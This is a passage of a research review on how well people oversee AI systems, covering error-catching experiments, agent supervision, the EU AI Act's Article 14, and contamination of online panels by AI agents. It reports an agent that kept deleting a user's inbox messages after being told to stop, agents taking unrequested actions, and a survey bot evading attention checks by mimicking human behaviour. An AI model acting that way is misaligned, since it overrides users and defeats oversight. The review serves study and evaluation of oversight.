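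Two experiments that another team ran with the same interface illustrate the pattern. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight will become harder as AI improves, because the reviewer will more often be less accurate than the AI.

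In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Designers often add explanations or confidence scores to help people spot errors, but neither made a significant difference on average.

The explanations may have failed because most participants never found out whether the AI had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included groups that learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment lasted one session, with 30 cases and no practice.

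When people got explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they got explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues compared experiments that also differed in other ways, and none of them assigned feedback at random. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds with the system.

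Feedback is also unavailable in many jobs that regulators worry about. For example, a hiring manager never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Supervising a coding agent

The October 2026 coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows in detail how people miss an agent's errors. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, all knew basic Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks, using an agent that wrote the code. In each round, the code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and a visible defect in the third. The order varied between participants.

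An automated check exposed the visible defects, and a comment explained what was wrong. Code with a silent defect passed the check. Participants' code had to pass before they could submit it, but the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed.

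Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 cases (39%) for which the researchers had a usable result. The margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, before allowing for the choice of defects. Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the easiest task, the billing program that ignored refunds, and 8% of the time in the hardest, so a different set of six defects could easily have given a very different average.

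Most people who missed a silent defect had checked the code in some way. The table shows how far they got.

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

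The most common problem, in 23 of the 71 cases, was that people's checks were too general. They did things such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect but did not understand what it meant. In four others, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. One participant who succeeded noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, so they tested this and the program failed.

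People fixed nearly twice as many silent defects in the second round. They checked no more often, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing their first results may have helped. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect traps and checked more thoroughly. But everyone received the same feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice.

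Programming experience also seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying missed defects. It was usually high when they missed a silent defect, and on average only slightly higher when they fixed one. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

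People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of this difference is the time needed to make the fix. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged overseers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore penalise the careful ones. Smart glasses and a watch recorded participants' eye movements and heart rate, but neither measure reliably predicted who would find the defect.

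Participants fixed 50% of silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 9% when a correct task came in between. Fading attention does not fully explain this drop. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the extra care after a failure had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%. Few people had a correct task in between, so chance differences in ability may explain much of the drop.

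### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clearer record of what an agent did helps people find its mistakes. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots of the pages it visited.

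In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Participants found the agent's record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

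The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake such as misreading a price.

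For the third study, the researchers built a new screen around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the old screen and half with the new one. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old screen and 37 of 48 with the new one.

This small improvement, two extra correct judgements, came from people rejecting fewer right answers. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people missed the same number of wrong answers, 11 of 24, with each screen.

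The new screen did seem to save time. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The new screen showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't, and these ticks may have reassured people. With only 12 participants, both differences are very uncertain.

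Many participants checked the answer by repeating the task in a browser. Several said they would not make this effort in everyday life, so they might miss more errors at work than they did in the study.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many agents ask permission before they act, because finding an error afterwards is too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of granting permission. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading financial records the task did not require.

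In one arm, participants approved or refused every action. In another, a language model reviewed the actions. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Participants who set rules were the least protected, letting through 148 of the 245 unrequested actions (60%). Participants who judged every action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions, and the model blocked about 15 points more.

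Most people used the rules to postpone decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and a rule allowed the other 15. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them.

The experiment cannot show why people with rules approved more of the unrequested actions than people without them, because the three designs differed in several ways at once. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

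Eighteen actions are also far fewer than an agent may take in an ordinary week. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. They recommend building pauses into the agent's work, rotating overseers and training people to recognise fatigue. Researchers could test each of these measures by random assignment, but they would need to follow people for much longer than one session.

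Approving actions one at a time is also weak because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer files and to email suppliers, but not to email the files to a supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other linked them to the actions' combined consequence. Comparing these two separates the effect of the arrangement from that of extra information. With 20 people per screen, however, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 percentage points or more, even if every decision were independent.

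In all of these experiments with agents, people either judged an action before it happened or inspected the agent's work afterward. None measured how well people stop an agent while it is doing harm. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox without doing so, and although she noticed in time and told it to stop, it continued.

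### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

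As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt

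A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The Act as adopted in 2024 made these duties apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Organisations should therefore check the latest version of the Act for the date.

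Article 14 does not state what share of errors overseers must catch. Several of its requirements concern what overseers know, and the experiments give reason to doubt that knowledge is enough. The hiring and banking professionals knew that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, and the programmers knew that the automated check was incomplete.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues compare checklists and experiments as ways to judge compliance, and regulators could use either or both. With a checklist based on Article 14, a regulator might check, for example, whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias.

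The main argument for a checklist is that everyone can know in advance what it requires. This matters most to small companies, which may have no compliance department and may avoid using AI if they cannot tell what the law requires. An auditor can also repeat a checklist after each update at little cost. A checklist can also cover overseers' authority and working time, which an experiment may leave out.

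The new screen for reviewing web agents would score well on a transparency checklist, but people using it missed just as many wrong answers. The Parliament Magazine's article gives another example. In 2018, a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. A human operator could take control, but the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. A longer checklist might have included a minimum warning time, but its writers would have to anticipate every such item.

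The article proposes that the law require randomised trials of oversight before a high-risk system can be used. If the trials showed that overseers could not prevent a system's biases, the organisation would not be allowed to use it in that form. The trials could also compare different screens, training courses or working hours.

Testing whether people catch AI errors would require staff who know how to design and analyse experiments. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such trials, for instance after an update to the system or a change of staff. A single experiment may also produce a wrong result, so regulators might have to wait for many studies of the same question.

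Regulators who choose a checklist still have to address whether oversight is effective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when its results are unclear. It would be better to use checklists for what an auditor can inspect, such as whether a stop button works, and experiments for what only a test can show, such as whether people will notice that they need to press it.

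### What a pass mark would have to specify

A minimum rate for catching AI errors means little unless it specifies both the people and the task. If a regulator had required overseers to catch at least half of an AI system's errors, the participants in the coding experiment would have passed easily on the billing task and failed badly on the hardest one. Overall, the advanced programmers would have passed and the beginners would have failed.

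The test participants should be the people who will do the job, with their usual training and workload. The rule should specify whether each overseer must reach the pass mark or only the group as a whole. The seeded errors should cover the system's known types of failure, and the most harmful types need their own pass mark. Otherwise, overseers could pass by catching many trivial errors while missing every dangerous one.

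Researchers must also choose how often errors occur in the test. Two-thirds of the coding tasks began with a defect, half of the web agent's answers in the third study were wrong, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's experiment were unrequested. At a realistic error rate, the same people might catch a smaller share of the errors.

To set the number of acceptable misses, a regulator has to decide how many errors may remain after review. For decisions with only two possible answers,

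errors remaining = e × (1 − H) + (1 − e) × F

Here e is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, H is the share of wrong outputs that overseers override, and F is the share of correct outputs that they override.

For example, suppose a lender's AI system makes the wrong decision on 2% of applications, and the regulator will accept uncaught errors on 0.5%. The overseers must then catch at least 75% of the errors. But if they also override 2% of the correct decisions, they add new errors on almost 2% of applications, which brings the total to about 2.5%, higher than the 2% error rate without overseers.

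To keep the total error rate below 1% while catching 75% of the errors, reviewers could override no more than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. They would have to be very good at telling right decisions from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 3.2. The limit can be looser if an override only sends the case to a second reviewer, because a false alarm then takes extra time but does not directly cause a wrong decision.

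The required catch rate also depends on the version of the system. If an update doubled the AI's error rate to 4%, overseers would have to catch 87.5% of the errors to keep uncaught errors at the same 0.5%. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the system would meet that limit without any overseers.

Finally, the regulator must decide how much evidence to demand. Catching 11 out of 11 seeded errors is enough to show with 95% confidence that overseers' catch rate is above 75%. But overseers who really catch 85% of errors would have only a 17% chance of getting all 11, so most good teams would fail. With 120 seeded errors and a pass mark of 99, the same overseers would pass about four times in five.

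These figures apply when each seeded error is an independent trial. The test would have to be larger if a few people reviewed most of the outputs or if the errors were all alike. At a realistic error rate of 2%, a test with 120 seeded errors needs 6,000 outputs, which would take 100 hours to review at one minute each. A large bank could split that work among a hundred loan officers and repeat the test after every major update. A clinic with three radiologists would need more than four working days from each of them, and the results would still be little help in predicting how well a fourth radiologist would catch errors.

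## Who takes part in crowd tests and how good their data are

Researchers who want hundreds of ordinary users usually go to an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to do studies for pay. Members of one panel, Prolific, give details such as their age, education and job, which researchers use to decide who may take part. Prolific's active pool has about 102,000 people in the United States, 54,000 in Britain and 13,000 in Canada, according to Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Very large studies can strain even a pool of this size. Prolific drew on its waiting list to help find 76,000 British participants in nine weeks for one study, according to Denison (2026), in *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments*.

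Prolific recommends paying about £9 an hour, and researchers can add a bonus for good work. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* paid £2.25 plus a performance bonus of up to £3. After a study, researchers approve or reject each submission for payment. Many studies admit only people with a high approval rate, but this rule probably excludes few careless workers. Researchers had approved 99.7% of the ordinary submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, so almost anyone could keep an approval rate above 90%.

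### Volunteers and population samples

The mix of participants also depends on who sees the study and chooses to take it. When Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to Prolific members in the three countries without setting quotas, 71% of the 2,500 participants were British, although British members make up only 32% of the combined pool. The time of day may have been one reason.

Quotas for age, sex and region would correct an imbalance like that, but panel members also differ from the public in ways that quotas don't cover, such as having a lot of practice at studies. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and they had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each in just over three years. In the survey of 2,500 members, 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. A sample that matches the census could still consist mostly of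 people who already know how to use a chatbot, which is a problem for a test of how well newcomers manage.

Some people also lie about who they are. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had volunteered online. It included four questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. If a survey of this kind found that 5% of people had followed dangerous advice from a chatbot, the true figure could be close to zero.

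Quotas can make this worse because bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic. A quota for either group may fill up with people who don't belong to it, and reweighting would then count their answers several times. In an earlier Pew study, 19% of volunteers who claimed to be Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, many about rare traits. In panels that recruit by random sampling, only 1% to 2% of all respondents did so.

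Mercer compared three ways to remove bogus respondents. Before any screening, 7% of people said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this share to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2% but rejected nearly half of the sample. Keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter register raised the share to 12%, because most of those who refused to give their details were genuine.

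All three methods also made the survey's estimate of the 2024 presidential vote slightly less accurate. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset the sample's lean towards the Democrats.

### How judgements of AI differ between groups

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings of 21 language models in late 2023 from 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, saw replies from up to four models and rated each reply. The team ran 33 separate national studies outside Britain and the United States to keep Europeans and North Americans from dominating the sample.

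The models' ranking depended on who rated them. PaLM 2, a Google model, ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Claude 2 did better in conversations on any topic people chose than in those on controversial subjects, and Zephyr, a small open model, showed the opposite pattern.

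These two effects are hard to separate because different people ask about different things. Older participants, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed between people of different backgrounds who had asked nearly identical questions, such as seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people varied widely.

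PRISM included British and American samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and sex, though some skew remained. Kirk and colleagues used these samples to test what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans suited the whole population at least as well as models chosen by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white people less well. The most popular model was the favourite of only 45% of the Americans who saw it alongside other models.

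Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe a much larger evaluation called HUMAINE. The three work for Prolific and recruited 23,404 of its members in Britain and the United States, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, then chose the better one or declared a tie on each of five qualities.

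Model rankings varied more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups. Many lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so some of this variation is noise, but noise should affect the three kinds of group about equally.

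HUMAINE also shows a limit of asking people which model they prefer. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when people were asked to pick an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge a model's safety. Neither dataset can show whether older people catch fewer AI errors than younger people, because that requires a test with known errors.

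### Dropout and exclusions

The delegation experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation* collected 293 submissions and kept 240. It excluded 18 people who failed comprehension questions and 35 who broke the rules, for example by trying to get at answers stored on the server. Everyone did the same three tasks, so these exclusions could not leave one task with better participants than another. However, the results describe only people who understood the instructions and didn't cheat, while a real product has other users too.

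Dropout is more dangerous when different arms get different versions of a system. Suppose a developer compares two warning screens, with 200 people in each arm, and neither screen changes how well people catch errors. In each arm, 60 people are careful and catch a seeded error 80% of the time, while the other 140 catch it 20% of the time. If everyone stayed, the catch rate would be 38% in both arms. But one screen is so long that half of the less careful people quit before they reach the error. Among the 130 who remain, 48% catch it. The long screen appears to raise the catch rate by 10 percentage points, but only because many of the less careful people have left.

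Recruiting more people would not remove this error, because the long screen would drive away the same share of them. Attention checks can have the same effect if they come after people have used the AI. People who work with a reliable AI may relax, fail a check and be excluded from the analysis, even though these are the people an oversight test is meant to find. Excluding people for doing badly at the task itself, as Chen and colleagues did in HINT's search tests, is riskier still, because the quality of the AI affects who passes.

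The simplest remedy is to put comprehension and attention checks before random assignment, so that the version people get cannot affect who passes. When people are lost after assignment, researchers should report how many each arm lost and keep everyone whose result they have. Similar numbers are reassuring, but the arms may still have lost different kinds of people.

Researchers can also calculate how far the missing people could have shifted the result. In the example, 62 people in the long-screen arm caught the error and 70 left. If none of the 70 would have caught it, the true rate is 31%, and if all of them would have, it is 66%. The effect of the long screen therefore lies between −7 and +28 percentage points, so researchers can't tell whether it helps.

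### Participants who get help from AI

Some participants ask a chatbot for the answers. Sehgal and colleagues compared 408 people's ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. They found that 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but in only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The rate did not rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

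The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. The estimate excludes help from other chatbots, which most of the 408 also used, but it is based on weekly ChatGPT users, who may cheat more than other members. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI and the payment decision was known.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found a higher rate of AI use than Sehgal and colleagues did. In a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin flagged people who said they had used AI or who pasted in text in ways that suggested it. On Prolific they flagged four of 50 people, or 8%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. Their survey also had several open-ended questions, which make pasting more likely, whereas Sehgal and colleagues covered studies of all kinds. On Amazon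 Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online work, Xu and Malkin flagged 84%.

Pasting alone is a weak sign of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. People may copy a term to look it up, so Xu and Malkin flagged people only for stronger patterns, such as copying a question and then pasting in at least ten words from elsewhere. They could not confirm which of the flagged people had used AI.

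Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of people on Mechanical Turk may have used AI even when copy and paste were blocked, and 29% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Asking people not to use AI may work better with conscientious participants. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who received this request were flagged, compared with four of 50 in another group, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

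In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds said they had noticed AI-written ones. Most of the 44 recognized them by a writing style that looked like AI, and only five used automated detectors. Neither method would help with multiple-choice answers and ratings, which appeared in 53% of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data.

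### Software posing as participants

An AI agent can also complete a study on its own. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built with o4-mini, an OpenAI model. For each run, the program gave the model an invented person's age, education, income and politics, and kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and typed with occasional mistakes. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When the survey included tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly, the agent usually declined to try.

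Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than remaining on a panel. An agent would need an account with a believable history and would have to evade the platform's checks on devices and on behaviour across many studies. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from testing the result. One of these critics works for Prolific and another has advised it, but their point about panels is sound, because Westwood showed what an agent can do once it is inside a survey and did not measure how many agents take surveys.

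Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, set out to count the AI agents that answer online surveys. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no people. One flagged typing that was too fast or too even. Another used instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

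Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 20% on a panel run by Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Researchers can correct such figures for false alarms:

share of AI answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the tests catch every agent, the estimated share of agents is about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of those flagged may be people who pasted in answers, which nobody did in the supervised sessions.

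The tests caught every agent that ran without human help, except one whose designer knew all of the tests in advance. That agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. As AI gets cheaper, cost will protect surveys less, so Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers vary their tests and keep developing new ones.

A study funded by Prolific found fewer AI agents among survey respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector flagged as AI under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody outside the company can check the detector, and he pointed to Prolific's financial interest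 in the result.

| Study | What it counted | Other platforms | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1% (Prolific) | Not measured |
| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted using AI | 8% (Prolific) | 84% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed a test for AI agents | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) | 41% |
| Prolific-funded study | Responses probably not written by a person | Under 1% (12 companies) | 16% |

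The studies counted different things, but all three that included Mechanical Turk found it far worse than Prolific. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Its problems predate chatbots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English, and some people bought and sold worker accounts on Facebook.

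Video checks may be a stronger way to screen out AI agents for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Celebi, Exley and colleagues, in *Mission Possible*, 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents.

### When the subject is people's judgement of AI

AI-written answers are a bigger problem when a study is about AI, because they can bias what it measures. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that had failed the AI tests and 1.04 among the others. It was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

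In an oversight test, a participant can paste the AI's output into a second chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Suppose people catch 40% of seeded errors by themselves and 90% with this help. If a tenth of participants secretly get help, the measured rate will be 45%. In an uplift study, secret AI use makes the measured benefit too small. If AI raises accuracy by 20 points and a tenth of the group without AI uses it anyway, the measured benefit will be only 18 points.

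An agent might also help confirm what the researchers hope to find. In a political experiment with two versions, Westwood's agent correctly guessed the purpose in 85% of runs of one version and 96% of runs of the other. Human participants who guess the purpose may also give the answers they think the researchers want, but copies of one agent would all shift their answers in the same direction.

At the rates on the better panels, these distortions are usually small. If 1% of answers come from AI, they can move a percentage by at most one point. That matters little for a catch rate of 40%, but it could make a true rate of 1% appear to be 2%. AI use also varies by task, so the overall rate may not apply to a particular study. More than half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included help with subjective answers, such as opinions and evaluations, which many studies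 of trust in AI collect.

People who oversee AI systems at work may also use a second AI. If their employers allow it, a realistic test should let participants use one and should record that use.

### Crowd workers as stand-ins for professionals

Even honest and attentive crowd workers may perform differently from the loan officers or radiologists who will oversee a system. Giving both groups the same outputs with the same seeded errors would test this directly, but the main oversight experiments have not made this comparison. Gaudeul and colleagues tested hiring and banking professionals, Yan tested people with no professional software background, and Dissanayake and colleagues tested young people who knew some Python.

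Comparing groups across separate studies is no substitute for testing them in the same study. For example, doctors using GPT-4 did much better at diagnosis in one trial than members of the public using chatbots did in another, but the trials used different cases and scoring, so the gap does not measure how much medical training helps.

Skill is the most obvious difference between the groups, and it probably matters a lot. In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did, though the experiment included few people at either level. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in banking, but they can give a few hours of training to a random subset of crowd workers to test whether the missing knowledge can be taught quickly.

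Crowd workers may have a stronger incentive to be accurate than professionals do. A participant whose bonus depends on accuracy earns more for each correct answer, while a loan officer's salary does not change if she misses an error on a given day. Researchers can test the effect of this incentive by varying the bonus. In the experiment on AI advice and people's willingness to say "I don't know", higher stakes made no clear difference to how much accuracy people lost, so better pay may not make crowd workers much more careful.

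Professionals are also accountable for their decisions, while crowd workers are anonymous and almost always get paid. Having to explain a decision to a manager could make people check more, or it could make them follow the AI if agreeing with an approved system is easier to defend than overriding it. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of crowd participants that they will have to justify some of their decisions in a live interview.

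Long hours on the job are harder to reproduce in a crowd test. HUMAINE took participants about 15 minutes and PRISM about 70, whereas an overseer may review cases all day for years. Long experience can teach people where a system fails, but it can also make them stop checking for failures. Crowd workers can return for several weeks, as they did in Velez and colleagues' study of hidden persuasion, but a few sessions a week would not reproduce a full working day.

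Differences in skill and working conditions can cancel out. Suppose crowd workers catch 40% of the errors in a test and professionals catch 60%, but the same professionals catch only 45% at work, where they are tired and rushed. The crowd result is close to the workplace result only because the crowd's lack of skill lowers the rate about as much as the professionals' working conditions do. If the employer halved the workload, the professionals might catch far more errors, and the crowd test would no longer be a good guide. To separate the two effects, researchers need to test some professionals under the same conditions as the crowd.

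Crowd workers can still be useful for choosing between two designs if they and professionals respond to the designs in the same way. That is plausible for a larger warning label, but less so for an explanation of a medical term, which could help the public but not doctors. Checking whether the two groups respond alike takes many professionals. If an explanation raised the crowd's catch rate by 14 percentage points and had no effect on professionals, a study would need about 800 people from each group to detect that difference reliably. With 50 professionals, it could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, however many crowd workers took part.

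## What can be learned when only a few people can be tested

Many studies cannot recruit even 50 professionals, because some experts are scarce and expensive. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work with and without AI. The trial took about 490 hours and cost roughly $74,000 in pay. At ChatBench's rates, the same money would have paid more than 10,000 participants.

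Long tasks also keep samples small. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people work in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. That took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, enough for about 34,000 crowd sessions of 40 minutes each.

Studies of dangerous uses are further limited because criminals and terrorists do not volunteer for experiments and companies keep many details secret. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Four were published without the number of participants. The largest of the other five had 100 participants, and one trial by Anthropic had only eight people in each group.

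Large trials can also take months to plan and run, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

### Interviews with uplift researchers

In a study published in March 2026, Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 researchers with experience of uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them about 16 studies. Six of the studies were about biology, and seven tried to assess how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for security or commercial reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about company practice.

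The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and only three had more than 1,000. The median was 110. With 110 people split equally between two arms and a success rate near 50%, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, a study of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of a statistically significant result.

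### Proxy participants and proxy tasks

A proxy participant stands in for someone whom researchers cannot test. One interviewee studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Students may gain more than lawyers from the information an AI system provides, but they may also miss more of its mistakes, so the study could overstate or understate the benefit to lawyers. The researcher could check by giving a few lawyers the same tasks. Researchers cannot run that check when students stand in for real attackers, whose motives and persistence may differ greatly from those of students paid by the hour.

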